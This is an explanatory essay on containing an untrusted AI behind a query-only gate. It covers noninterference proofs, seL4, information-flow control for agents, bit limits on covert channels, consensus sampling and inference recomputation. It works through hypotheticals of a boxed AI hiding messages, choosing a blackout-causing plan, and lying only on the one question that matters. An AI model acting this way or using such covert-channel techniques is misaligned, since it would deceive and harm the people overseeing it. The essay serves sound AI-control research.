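Mathematicians follow this rule whenever they treat several descriptions as one object, and some software enforces it. Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, lets users form a quotient type, in which objects related by a chosen equivalence count as equal. The Lean Language Reference's *Quotients* chapter explains that to define a function on such a type, the programmer gives the operation Quot.lift an ordinary function f on the underlying objects and a proof that f(a) = f(b) whenever a and b are related. If the objects are solutions and f is a query, this is exactly the proof that the gate requires.

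For example, the pair (n, k) can represent the whole number n − k, so (4, 7) and (1, 4) both stand for −3. Swapping the entries gives (7, 4) and (4, 1), which both stand for 3, so negation is a legitimate function on the quotient. "What is the first entry?" gives 4 for one pair and 1 for the other, so there is no proof that equivalent pairs give the same answer, and Lean will not accept it. The parcel list from the delivery van is a standard case. Lean's mathematical library defines a multiset (a collection in which order does not matter but repeats count) as a quotient of lists by reordering, as LeanSearch, a search tool for the library, shows.

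The Lean reference calls a quotient type an "impenetrable abstraction barrier". It also describes an alternative, in which the programmer chooses one canonical representative for each equivalence class and stores only that. Functions then need no proof that they treat equivalent values alike, but not every quotient can be built this way. An operator faces the same choice between normalizing the solution and restricting the questions.

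Lean's barrier exists in its logic but not in the computer's memory. On the Lean community's chat, Hernández and Pechersky (2024) discussed why Lean can print the elements of a finite set, which seems to require looking inside a quotient. Pechersky explained that the running program still holds the original list and prints that. Lean labels the operation "unsafe" and does not allow proofs about it, so the operation cannot produce a contradiction. But printed output matters for a gate, so a gate built on Lean would have to reject queries that use unsafe operations and put every reply into a fixed format. Otherwise even "which nodes share a's colour?" could leak one bit through the order of the reply, because "a, d" and "d, a" are the same set.

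Programmers use a looser version of the idea in abstract data types, which give access to data only through a fixed list of operations. A program can add an item to a set or check whether the set contains it, without seeing whether the computer stores the set as a list or a tree. Goguen and Meseguer drew on work on abstract data types when they modelled security in terms of the commands available to each user. But an abstract data type hides the storage only if its designer leaves out every operation that reveals it. The result of an operation that returns "any one element" would usually depend on how the set is stored, and trying to prove that the result is the same for every storage method would expose this dependence.

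History-independent data structures hide their history even from someone who reads the memory. Their layout depends only on their present contents and, in some versions, on random numbers, not on the sequence of operations that produced them. If a voting machine stored ballots in the order they were cast, anyone with its memory card and the attendance list could match votes to voters. A history-independent layout prevents this. Invariant queries offer no such protection against someone who copies the box's memory, because the AI's arbitrary choices are still stored there.

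### Asking for the next action

Many useful solutions are programs that take in observations and return actions over time. Two such programs are equivalent if they return the same actions for every possible sequence of observations, even if they store information differently internally.

Two programs could direct the delivery van. One keeps the full list of ten addresses and a counter that shows how far the driver has got. The other deletes each address after the delivery. Their memories soon differ, but the driver hears the same addresses in the same order from both.

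Nobody can check every possible sequence one by one. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a way to avoid this, in a version of an "unwinding theorem" that goes back to Goguen and Meseguer. The theorem reduces a claim about whole histories to conditions on single steps. One first decides which states of the system should look alike to a given user, and then proves three things:

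- States that look alike give the same output when the user acts. Rushby calls this output consistency.
- States that look alike still look alike after the same action, which he calls step consistency.
- An action by anyone who must not interfere with the user leaves the state looking the same to her.

Noninterference then follows by induction on the length of the history. Rushby had a computer check his main theorem, which generalizes this one, because earlier attempts at it contained mistakes.

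In the van example, two states are alike if the same addresses remain in the same order. Both programs return the first remaining address, so output consistency holds. After a delivery, both move on to the next address and the remaining addresses still match, so step consistency holds too. The last condition holds if the AI is switched off, since it then takes no actions.

Output consistency corresponds to the invariant-query rule, but "next action please" also needs step consistency because each request changes the state. Suppose one route runs from Mill Lane to Oak Street to High Street, and another from Mill Lane to High Street to Oak Street. The first request returns Mill Lane for both routes, but the second returns Oak Street for one and High Street for the other.

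If solutions are equivalent when they behave the same way over time, the query "next action please" is invariant by definition, and the user doesn't need to prove that it is. The remaining difficulty is the requirement that all accepted solutions be equivalent, which holds only if the specification allows a single behaviour. Most practical specifications allow many. Even when a specification allows only one, questions about anything besides behaviour, such as "how long is your program?" or "why did you choose this street?", are generally not invariant.

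### Conditions that the box must meet

The gate must fix the solution before the first query. This matters when the accepted solutions are not all equivalent, because replacing one with another could then change an answer. If the link between c and d is removed from the graph, node d may match either a or c, so there are twelve valid colourings in two classes. "Do a and d share a colour?" and "do c and d share a colour?" always have opposite answers, so a fixed solution conveys one bit however many questions the user asks. If the AI could swap solutions between queries, it could send a new bit with every reply, even to a repeated question, and choose each bit to suit what the user had just asked. It could even get the gate to answer "yes" to both questions, which no single colouring allows.

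Trusted code must compute every answer from the stored solution without consulting the AI. If the gate passed questions to the AI, the AI's replies might not match the solution the gate had checked. The code must also handle hostile data safely, since the AI may have written its solution to exploit a bug in the program that reads it.

If a query crashes or never finishes on one colouring but works on an equivalent one, the user learns from the failure which kind of colouring the AI chose. The proof of invariance therefore has to cover errors and time limits as well as ordinary replies.

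The gate must decide whether to refuse a query based only on the query and the accompanying proof. If it refused "what colour is a?" only when a was red, the refusal would reveal that a is red. The gate must also control the timing of its replies, because equivalent solutions can take different amounts of time to search. For example, a query that looks for one parcel in a list finishes sooner if the AI put that parcel near the front.

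### Why nobody has to analyse the AI

The induction compares two solutions and depends on what the queries compute, so it holds regardless of what produced the solutions or what goals the AI had. This means the proof doesn't require predicting the AI's behavior, which matters because predicting what an arbitrary program will do is impossible in general.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the halting problem to argue against containment. In the paper, a machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to decide whether running a given program on a given input causes harm. If a perfect harm detector existed, it could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any program T stops on any input I. We could write a new program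 that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm if and only if T stops on I, so the detector's answer would tell us whether T stops. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every program and input.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people can formally verify restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligent machine would not belong to such a class because it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* disputes part of the argument. It finds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a given trait of a machine is decidable, so deciding containment is not necessarily impossible.

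Query-only access does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. However complicated the AI is, the operator verifies only the gate and the queries, which can be short programs written so that people can prove things about them. The design also drops the requirement in Alfonseca and colleagues' definition that everything harmless be let through. Their theorem rules out a detector that classifies every program correctly, but a gate that refuses any query lacking a proof can be safe even if it refuses some harmless ones.

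The two results also concern different properties. Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether a program will cause harm. Noninterference requires only that the AI's choice not affect the transcript, so a user can still do harm with a correct answer that the AI had no power to change.

### The seL4 kernel

The induction assumes that the gate is the only way out of the box. Engineers have come close to proving a condition of this kind for real software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls how they communicate. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) gave the first complete machine-checked proof that the code of a general-purpose microkernel enforces a policy on information flow. Their proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C, whereas earlier proofs covered hand-made models of operating-system kernels.

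The property proved for seL4 is a variant of intransitive noninterference, which suits the box well. Ordinary noninterference either forbids one part of a system from affecting another or allows it. The intransitive version can let A affect C only through B. Rushby's example is an encryption device in which messages may pass from the secret side to the public network only through the encryption unit or a bypass for address headers. An operator could put the AI in one partition of an seL4 system, the gate in a second and the network connection in a third. The policy would allow information to flow from the AI to the gate and from the gate to the network, but not directly from the AI to the network. The kernel's proof would then support the claim that everything passes through the gate, and the invariance proofs would cover what the gate lets out.

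Murray and colleagues assume all the programs running on the kernel are malicious and work together, which covers an AI helped by other programs on the machine. They also allow for an attacker who knows all the system's code. The kernel gives each partition a fixed slice of time in a fixed rotation, so one partition cannot signal to another by affecting which runs next. A partition can hold a complete copy of Linux with its applications, so the contained software can be complex.

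An earlier proof that the C code does what its specification requires had taken about 25 person-years. That proof let Murray and colleagues reason about the much simpler specification and apply the result to the code, which they estimate saved them about nine-tenths of the work. They found no information leak that required a change to the kernel's code, but they found features that must be forbidden between partitions. For example, deleting a permission could have effects visible to another partition.

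The proof assumes that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code are correct, and that devices do not write directly to memory. It does not cover timing, so a partition can, for example, overrun its time slice by calling the kernel just before a switch. Heiser (2026) notes that the compiler is hundreds of thousands of lines long and probably has bugs. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations* page, at least one version of the kernel also has a proof about the compiled program, which reduces the need to trust the compiler. The page also states that no verified version accounts for debugging interfaces or start-up.

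In 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* page reported that the company Proofcraft had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. The page also describes seL4 17.0.0, a release that fixes problems in unverified versions of the kernel and in code that the proofs do not cover. Anthropic had reported several of these problems. An operator who relies on the kernel therefore has to check that the box uses only the verified parts.

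### Information-flow control for AI agents

Developers have recently applied similar ideas to AI agents, which read files, call other programs and act for their users. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) survey the field and treat information-flow control as one of four families of protection. The others set policies, establish who is acting for whom, and check individual actions. Information-flow systems typically label data by its source or by who may see it, and block transfers the labels forbid. They depend on accurate labels and sound rules for releasing information.

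*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) adapts noninterference to agents that read untrusted text. It compares an agent reading an attacker's text with the same agent reading harmless text that contains the same permitted information. The agent passes if the swap changes the probability of a forbidden output by at most a small amount ε. The invariance theorem is stricter because it allows no change and covers the whole transcript.

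Alpay and Alpay also distinguish describing a boundary from enforcing one. A prompt that warns a language model not to reveal a secret still lets the model read it, so safety depends on how the model behaves. A filter that removes the secret beforehand prevents the model from reading it. In experiments on two small Qwen3 models, they search the output for exact marker strings. They point out that finding a marker proves a leak, but that the test would miss a paraphrase and so cannot rule leaks out.

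TACIT, the system described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to query-only access. Agents write their actions as Scala programs, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. Sensitive data arrives inside a type called Classified. The agent's code may apply a function to the hidden value only if the function is pure, meaning that it cannot write to a file, use the network or have any other outside effect. The result is also wrapped in Classified, and if the code tries to print it, the agent sees only asterisks.

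Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, using malicious requests and instructions planted in files. No secret appeared in either agent's output with the Classified type, but without it secrets appeared in 2 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 with MiniMax M2.5. The protected agents still had success rates of 99.2% and 90.0% on their legitimate tasks. The type does not cover timing, so an agent could leak a bit of information by making its function run longer for some secrets than for others.

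TACIT never releases the results of its pure functions to the agent, whereas the gate is meant to give users answers. A gate could still borrow the design by keeping the solution in a type like Classified, letting users write pure functions on it, and unwrapping a result only when the user has supplied a proof of invariance.

Most of these systems protect data from the AI or from people who try to manipulate the AI. In TACIT the hidden value belongs to the user and the AI writes the code that works on it, whereas in the box the AI writes the hidden value and the user writes the code. When a TACIT agent prints a classified value, the system withholds the text from the agent but displays it in full on the user's terminal. This protects the user's secrets, but any message that the agent's code has put into the text reaches the user intact.

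## How many bits the AI can still send, and what they can do

Invariant queries hide which of several equivalent solutions the AI chose. But most specifications accept several classes of equivalent solutions, and the answers can reveal which class the AI picked.

Suppose committees a, b, c and d again need one of three days each, but the links ab, bc, cd and da now form a cycle. If a and c share a colour (3 ways), b and d can each take either of the other two colours, which makes 12 colourings. If a and c have different colours (6 ways), b and d must both take the third, which makes 6 more. An AI that hands over one of these 18 colourings can send log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits. If the operator declares the colours interchangeable, only three classes remain, and the limit falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

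| Class | Do a and c share a colour? | Do b and d share a colour? | Colourings in the class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a with c, b with d | yes | yes | 6 |
| a with c, b and d apart | yes | no | 6 |
| b with d, a and c apart | no | yes | 6 |

A user who asks only about a and c gets one of two answers, so the AI can send her at most one bit. If she also asks about b and d, she can tell all three classes apart. She could then work out the answer to any invariant query herself, so more questions give the AI no further influence.

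The general limit comes from counting transcripts. Let there be N classes of accepted solutions, and let the user ask k yes-or-no queries, each of which may depend on earlier answers. Every answer splits her path in two, so k answers lead to at most 2ᵏ different transcripts. Equivalent solutions always lead to the same transcript, so there are also at most N. The AI can therefore choose among at most min(N, 2ᵏ) transcripts, plus one more if it refuses to submit an acceptable solution. Its limit in bits is

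log₂(min(N, 2ᵏ) + 1).

For the cycle of committees and two queries, this is log₂ 4, or exactly 2 bits. If each query has m possible replies instead of two, mᵏ replaces 2ᵏ. A more exact count is often possible. A driver with ten deliveries who asks only for the first three stops can get at most 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 different sequences, or about 9.5 bits, however many routes the specification allows.

The user can keep 2ᵏ small by asking fewer questions. To use N, the operator has to prove an upper bound on the number of classes, and counting solutions is usually harder than finding one. Tightening the specification can be easier. If the committees must use as few days as possible, the only class that remains has a and c on one day and b and d on another, and the AI can then only answer or refuse.

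Large problems tend to have far too many classes for this. A hundred separate groups of four committees, with each group linked in a cycle, have 3¹⁰⁰ classes, or about 158 bits. Bits from separate problems also add up. An AI that can choose among 4 transcripts on each of 30 days can choose among 4³⁰ sequences, which is 60 bits.

### Measuring a leak

Computer scientists study such limits in a field called quantitative information flow. They usually consider how much someone who sees a program's output can learn about a secret, such as a password or a private record. In the box, the secret is whatever message the AI tries to send, and the observer is anyone who reads the transcript.

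One measure is the channel's capacity, the greatest average amount of information that a sender can get through with the best possible code. Another is min-entropy leakage, which Geoffrey Smith proposed in 2009. It compares the observer's chance of guessing the whole secret in one try before and after seeing the output:

leakage = log₂(chance after ÷ chance before).

If the gate uses no random numbers, the maximum of either measure is the logarithm of the number of possible transcripts, so the counting argument covers both. If the gate does use random numbers, the two measures can differ widely. Suppose a channel delivers all of a 64-bit message one time in eight and otherwise delivers nothing. It carries 64 ÷ 8 = 8 bits on average, the same as a channel that always delivers the first 8 bits of the message. But the observer's chance of getting the whole message is about 1 in 8 with the unreliable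 channel and 1 in 2⁵⁶ with the reliable one, so the min-entropy leakage is 61 bits for the first and 8 bits for the second. An operator who fears that one complete message will get out should not rely on the average.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses a measure called maximal leakage, which suits a gate that draws random numbers. It is the logarithm of a sum over all possible outputs, where each output contributes the highest probability with which any of the sender's messages would produce it. For a gate without randomness, each transcript the AI can bring about contributes 1, so the measure equals the counting bound. For the unreliable channel, each of the 2⁶⁴ messages contributes 1/8, so the sum is 2⁶¹ and the leakage is 61 bits.

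### Two bits a day

Dalrymple's 2024 proposal would limit the AI's hidden messages to perhaps two bits a day, whether they go to people, insecure computer systems or machines that synthesise biological sequences. He gave no argument for this figure. It amounts to 730 bits a year, enough to encode about 155 letters.

The allowance of two bits a day runs out quickly. One timetable for four committees in a cycle uses all of it if the user asks both questions and the AI can refuse. A list of ten parcels in an order the AI chooses would use almost eleven days' worth.

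Dalrymple's random draw, for problems with too many acceptable solutions, relies on "entropy regularization", which means pushing the system towards spreading its choices as evenly as possible over everything that is correct. He would then bound how far the actual draw departs from an even one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the probability that the system produces behaviour y, and q(y) is the probability under the even draw, the divergence is the sum over all y of

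p(y) × log₂(p(y) ÷ q(y)).

With eight acceptable routes, the even draw gives each a probability of 1/8. A system that always takes the same route has a divergence of 3 bits from the even draw, which is as much as the AI could send by choosing the route itself. If the system takes one favoured route half the time and divides the rest equally, the divergence is about 0.6 bits. If it takes the favoured route only a quarter of the time, the divergence falls to about 0.08 bits. If the divergence stays below D bits for every message the AI might send, the AI can send at most D bits per draw on average.

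The average can again be small even when the AI has made a disaster much more likely. Suppose that one acceptable plan in a million would be a disaster. An AI that raises the disaster's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, and leaves the other plans equally likely, causes a divergence of only about 0.12 bits. This is well within a limit of two bits a day, although the disaster is now ten thousand times more likely. An operator who worries about rare disasters therefore needs to limit how much the AI can multiply the probability of any single plan, as well as the average.

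### Making the draw fair

Dalrymple suggested generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to build objects piece by piece, producing each possible object with a probability proportional to its score. If every correct plan has the same score, a perfectly trained network is equally likely to produce any of them. Other training methods may also work. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) proves that a method for fine-tuning generative models, derived from GFlowNets, is equivalent to an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm.

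Any real network only approximates the even draw, so the operator must still bound its bias. Dalrymple hoped for a proof of such a bound or a statistical estimate that holds with high probability. Sampling alone gives weak assurance about rare events. If a plan should come up once in a million draws and the AI made it a hundred times likelier, it would still probably not appear in a thousand test runs.

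The random numbers need protection too. Dalrymple wanted "certified randomness", random numbers that come with evidence that nobody could have chosen or predicted them. Suppose the AI submits a table that assigns each of the eight routes to one of the eight possible results of three coin flips. Each route has an equal chance, but an AI that knew the flips in advance could assign its preferred route to the result that was going to come up. The operator must lock the table before anyone draws the numbers.

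For small problems, the gate can get a fair draw without a trained network. It requires the AI to list at least j acceptable solutions, no two of them equivalent, and picks one at random. It can confirm that two solutions are not equivalent by finding an invariant query that gives different answers for them. Each solution on the list has a probability of at most 1/j, so with N classes in total the maximal leakage is at most log₂(N/j) bits, not counting refusal. In the example with eight routes, the AI can send one bit if it must list four of them and nothing if it must list all eight. The method doesn't work for the 3¹⁰⁰ timetables, because nobody can list a useful fraction of them.

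Eliminating the leak may be impossible for larger problems. A commenter in the same online discussion predicted that computing time would grow with log(1/ε), where ε is the leak the operator will tolerate, and this grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The commenter expected a leak of about a bit per sentence, or a thousand bits in a thousand sentences. The operator might then be sure that the AI can't send a gigabyte, but couldn't guarantee a much stricter limit. The formula alone is less discouraging, since reducing the leak from a thousandth of a bit to a millionth would only double the log(1/ε) factor. It is still unknown whether a real system could achieve such a small leak and prove it.

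### Answers from a short list

An operator can also limit how many bits the AI sends without knowing anything about the solutions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, co-written by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a "low-bandwidth oracle" that must pick its answer from a short list fixed beforehand. If the list has n answers, each reply carries at most log₂ n bits, so a reply from a list of four carries at most two.

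The fact that the operator writes the list of possible answers matters at least as much as the list's length. An operator who asks for advice in free text might receive a persuasive argument for something she had never considered. If she asks which of four depots a van should start from, the answer will be one of those four. She can consider each answer in advance and leave out any she would not be willing to follow if the AI had chosen it for bad reasons.

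This design needs no specification and no check of the solution, so the oracle's answers may be wrong. They can also be self-fulfilling, as a forecast of a bank failure can be. The number of bits the oracle can send has no upper limit. A hundred questions with four possible answers each allow 200 bits, because the answers need not agree with one another. In the box, one stored solution fixes all the answers about a problem, so the limit stays at log₂(N + 1) bits however many questions are asked.

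Short lists of possible answers do not suit tasks whose answer nobody can write down in advance. An operator who could list four designs for a new catalyst, including one that works, would already have done most of the design work.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues limit how many bits answers of any length can carry. They use several AI models and release only outputs that enough of them might have produced. Their method, consensus sampling, assumes that at least s of the k models are safe, but not that anyone knows which. It requires sampling outputs from each model and calculating each model's probability of producing any given output, both of which language models normally allow.

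The operator sets a number of rounds, R. Each round works as follows:

- The program picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it.
- It calculates the probability that each of the k models would have given to that output.
- It averages the s smallest of these probabilities and divides the result by the average of all k. It releases the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
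- If it does not release the output, it starts another round. After R unsuccessful rounds it gives no answer.

Suppose there are three models, two safe and one unsafe. The safe models would produce an ordinary answer with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and the unsafe model would never produce it. The two smallest probabilities, 0 and 0.01, average 0.005, which is half the average of all three, 0.01. The program therefore releases this answer half the time it comes up. Now suppose the unsafe model always produces a text with a hidden message, and each safe model would produce that text with a probability of one in a million. The two smallest probabilities average one in a million and all three average about a third, so when the text comes up, the program releases it only about three times in a million.

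The unsafe models can send at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, whether the answer is one word or a whole book. With R = 3, the limit is two bits. Kalai and colleagues prove the limit by describing another procedure that gives exactly the same results. In that procedure, the safe models first draw R candidate answers by themselves. The unsafe models then affect only which candidate comes out, or whether none does, so there are R + 1 possible outcomes.

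Consensus sampling also limits harm directly. For any set of bad outputs, the probability of releasing one is at most R times the average probability that the safe models would produce one. Nobody has to define or recognise the bad outputs. If the safe models would, on average, write a certain kind of sabotaged program once in a billion answers, consensus sampling with R = 3 would release one at most three times in a billion.

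Kalai and colleagues built three sources from the image generator Janus-Pro-7B. Two were ordinary, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in every picture. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 pictures made by the third source. Choosing a source at random would release such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling released none for 30 prompts. It gave no answer for 37% of the prompts with one round, but answered all of them with four. The test was easy because the third source gave a probability of 1 to its own picture and 0 to everything else, which made its pictures stand out. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could also still be as high as 12%.

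The harder requirement is that the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign. Identical models score 1, and models with no output in common score 0. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of getting no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. Forty-four rounds bring it below 1%, but let the AI send about 5.5 bits. However, the overlap of ordinary language models can shrink exponentially as their answers get longer, because small differences in style accumulate, and the program would then almost never answer.

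Short, tightly specified answers do better. Kalai and colleagues give yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas as examples. They also suggest steering all the models towards one "canonical distribution". This could be the output distribution of a small, weak model that is unlikely to hide anything, restricted to answers that pass a check. For a mathematical question, it would be the small model's distribution over valid proofs.

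A more basic difficulty for the operator of a box is that consensus sampling rejects solutions the safe models would practically never find. The reason to use a powerful untrusted AI is often that no trusted one can solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because a model that finds a solution no other model can find might be the malicious one. The limit on bits also applies to each answer separately, so the bits add up over many answers, and it fails if fewer than s models are safe.

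### Recomputing the output

A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each token (a word or piece of a word) according to the probabilities it has calculated. Anyone with the same model, prompt and random numbers can repeat the calculation. If the output matches, nobody used those random choices to insert a message.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed such a check to protect AI companies from theft of their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They assume that an attacker controls the servers that run the model and hides the weights in ordinary replies to get them out. A separate trusted server recomputes a random sample of replies and looks for tokens that the untampered program would not have produced.

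The match is not always perfect, because computer chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. When two tokens are almost tied, an honest run might produce either. The check has to tolerate these cases, and an attacker can hide information in them. Rinberg and colleagues put an upper limit on the leak by counting the tokens that the check would accept at each position and adding up the logarithms of those counts. They found that only about 2% of positions left a choice. If each of these allows two tokens, a reply of 1,000 tokens can leak about 20 bits. An attacker free to pick every token from a vocabulary of 131,000 could send about 17,000 bits in a reply of the same length.

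The tests covered four models, using 500 prompts from real chats and replies of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, the check left an attacker less than 0.5% of the information that the replies could otherwise have carried. Stealing the weights would therefore take more than 200 times as long. In one example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

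Work in 2026 has moved these figures in both directions. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* found that suitably chosen prompts reduce the slowdown from 200-fold to between 60-fold and 118-fold. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* predicted outputs exactly across several generations of NVIDIA chips once the conditions of the run were known, so a check of this kind can simply pass or fail an output without allowing for rounding errors.

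Others want to use recomputation to enforce AI agreements between parties who do not trust each other. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, Petrie and Mühlhäuser (2026) propose sending all of a computing centre's traffic through a checkpoint, then testing how well a permitted computation predicts randomly selected outputs. Better predictions leave less room for results from undeclared work. They describe a plan for a prototype but report no measurements. Recomputation also misses messages carried in a signal's timing or physical form. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a separate gateway device for these in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

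Recomputation catches someone who tampers with a model's output, but Rinberg and colleagues state that it offers no defence against a model whose intended behaviour is to reveal its weights. If a boxed AI itself hides a message in its solution, an exact rerun will produce the same solution with the same message, and the check will pass. Recomputation does stop the AI from using random numbers or rounding errors as an extra channel. But the AI can still send a message through its choice among acceptable solutions, so the operator still has to limit that choice by counting classes or drawing at random.

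### How one bit can do great harm

All these methods limit how much information the AI can send, in the hope that a small amount can do little harm. Schroeder de Witt argues that this does not hold when the sender is strategic, meaning that it can reason about which information would have the greatest effect.

His argument starts from Lampson's service program, which can leak its customer's data to its owner through the bill. Suppose the customer has reduced this leak to one bit. A program written without strategy in mind doesn't select which part of her data to leak, so the bit would probably be useless. But a strategic service can work out which yes-or-no fact would hurt her most, such as whether she is likely to default on a loan.

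The owner must also know which fact the bit refers to. The service and the owner could agree on this beforehand, but they may not have to. People who cannot communicate often coordinate by choosing what stands out to everyone, which game theorists call a Schelling point. If the service and the owner both know that her credit risk is the most valuable fact, the service doesn't have to use any of the channel to identify the subject, and the one bit only has to convey "yes" or "no".

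Schroeder de Witt argues that a small leak no longer implies a small loss, because the sender chooses what to keep according to the damage it will do. He agrees that the limit on bits remains correct, and one could describe the sender's choice as efficient compression, which information theory has always allowed. He also acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow already weigh leaks by their value to an adversary. But in their models the analyst specifies what the adversary values, and strategic agents may pick a fact that the analyst never considered.

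The argument describes what could happen in the worst case and does not estimate how often it would. It also requires that some short, damaging fact exists. Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which lets an operator infer a limit on harm from a limit on bits:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
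- The channel's remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is the average number of bits needed to convey it.

Theft of a model's weights usually meets the capacity condition. A thief needs most of a terabyte, and a few bits are useless, so a 200-fold slowdown gives real protection. A medical diagnosis is at the other extreme, since one bit fully reveals it when the patient is equally likely to have the disease or not. The condition is even stricter for a rarer disease because the diagnosis has less entropy, only about 0.08 bits if one person in a hundred has the disease.

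*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) reports that large language models are beginning to show an ability to hide messages. It proposes measuring a hidden message by its usefulness instead of its length. A "receiver" who may know the code and a trusted "sentinel" of similar ability who does not each attempt a task with and without the suspicious text. If the text helps the receiver more than the sentinel, the difference, called the "steganographic gap", indicates hidden content. The gap would be large even for a one-bit message if that bit changed an important decision, and zero for a message of any length that nobody could use. The result depends on the auditor's choice of task and sentinel, so a test on the wrong task could miss a damaging bit.

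### A user who acts on the answers

In Schroeder de Witt's example, the receiver is the service's owner, who is dishonest. A boxed AI may not need an accomplice, because an honest user who follows the AI's answers can carry out its choice.

Suppose an electricity company asks a box for a maintenance plan, and the specification accepts exactly two plans. One shuts down a major power line in January, the other in July. The gate confirms that either plan meets every stated requirement. The AI has noticed signs of an exceptionally cold January, which the specification does not mention, and picks the January plan because it will cause a blackout. The company asks "when do we shut down the line?" and acts on the reply. The AI has used one bit, its choice between the two plans, and has hidden nothing in the usual sense.

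Two of Schroeder de Witt's conditions give the company no protection. The company put the AI in a box because the AI might be strategic, so it can't assume otherwise. The company shares no secret code with the AI, but that doesn't help, because "January" means the same to both. The steganographic gap would also be zero, because a trusted sentinel would understand the reply as well as the company does.

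The capacity condition can still help if the harmful plan would be unlikely without the AI's influence. When the company chooses between January and July, the AI can send at most 1 bit, but with only two plans and no random draw, that is enough to bring about the disaster with certainty. Another problem might have a thousand acceptable plans, one of them disastrous, and a gate that requires the AI to list at least 500 different plans and draws one at random. The AI can again send at most log₂(1000/500) = 1 bit, but the chance of the disastrous plan is at most 1 in 500, twice what it would be in a fair draw from all thousand.

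Consensus sampling works for the same reason. It limits how much the unsafe models can multiply the probability of anything the safe models would rarely do. A limit on the number of transcripts does not give this protection by itself. If the AI can choose freely among four transcripts and one of them leads to disaster, the two-bit limit does not stop the AI from choosing that one.

People can also examine a short list of transcripts. Before asking anything, the electricity company could write down what it would do after each possible reply and consider whether the result would be acceptable. It would probably notice that a shutdown in January is risky and add a rule about cold weather to the specification. With two bits a day, the company has four cases to examine each morning. But if its decisions build on one another for a month, there are 4³⁰, or about a billion billion, possible sequences,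 and the company could miss a plan that unfolds over several weeks if it examines only one day at a time.

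## Keeping the AI from knowing what is asked

An AI that answers questions live can tailor each answer to the question. Suppose an electricity company asks an AI a hundred questions. The company already knows the answers to 99 of them and asks those only as a test. The other is "when do we shut down the line?" An AI that reads the questions may recognise the one that matters, lie about it and answer the rest correctly. If it can't tell the questions apart and lies about one at random, it has a 99% chance of lying on a test question, where the company will catch it.

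Hiding the questions helps when the AI has to answer them, perhaps because there are too many possible questions to store every answer. It also helps when the solution sits on a machine whose owner the user does not trust. The company doesn't need to hide them when trusted code answers from a stored solution and the AI is off.

### Two servers and eight bits

In private information retrieval (PIR), a database is a string of n bits, and the user wants the bit at position i without revealing i. She could download the whole database, but this is slow and gives her the entire solution. Chor, Goldreich and colleagues, in *Private Information Retrieval*, asked whether she could do better if several servers held copies. They set two conditions. The user must always recover the right bit from servers that follow the protocol. And for any query q that a server might receive, the chance of receiving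 it must be the same for every position the user might want:

Pr[query = q, given i] = Pr[query = q, given j], for all i and j.

A server then learns nothing from its query, even with unlimited computing power.

Their simplest scheme uses two servers. Suppose the database is 10110010 and the user wants the fourth bit, which is 1. She flips a coin for each of the eight positions to pick a random set, say {1, 2, 7}, and sends it to server A. She sends server B the same set with position 4 added (or removed, if it was already there). Each server replies 1 if the database has an odd number of 1s at the positions in its set, and 0 otherwise.

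| Server | Positions it receives | Bits at those positions | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 7 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The two sets differ only at position 4, so the replies differ exactly when the fourth bit is 1. Server A receives a set chosen by eight coin flips, and server B receives the set given by the same flips with one reversed. A reversed coin flip is just as random, so each server is equally likely to receive any of the 256 possible sets, whichever bit the user wants.

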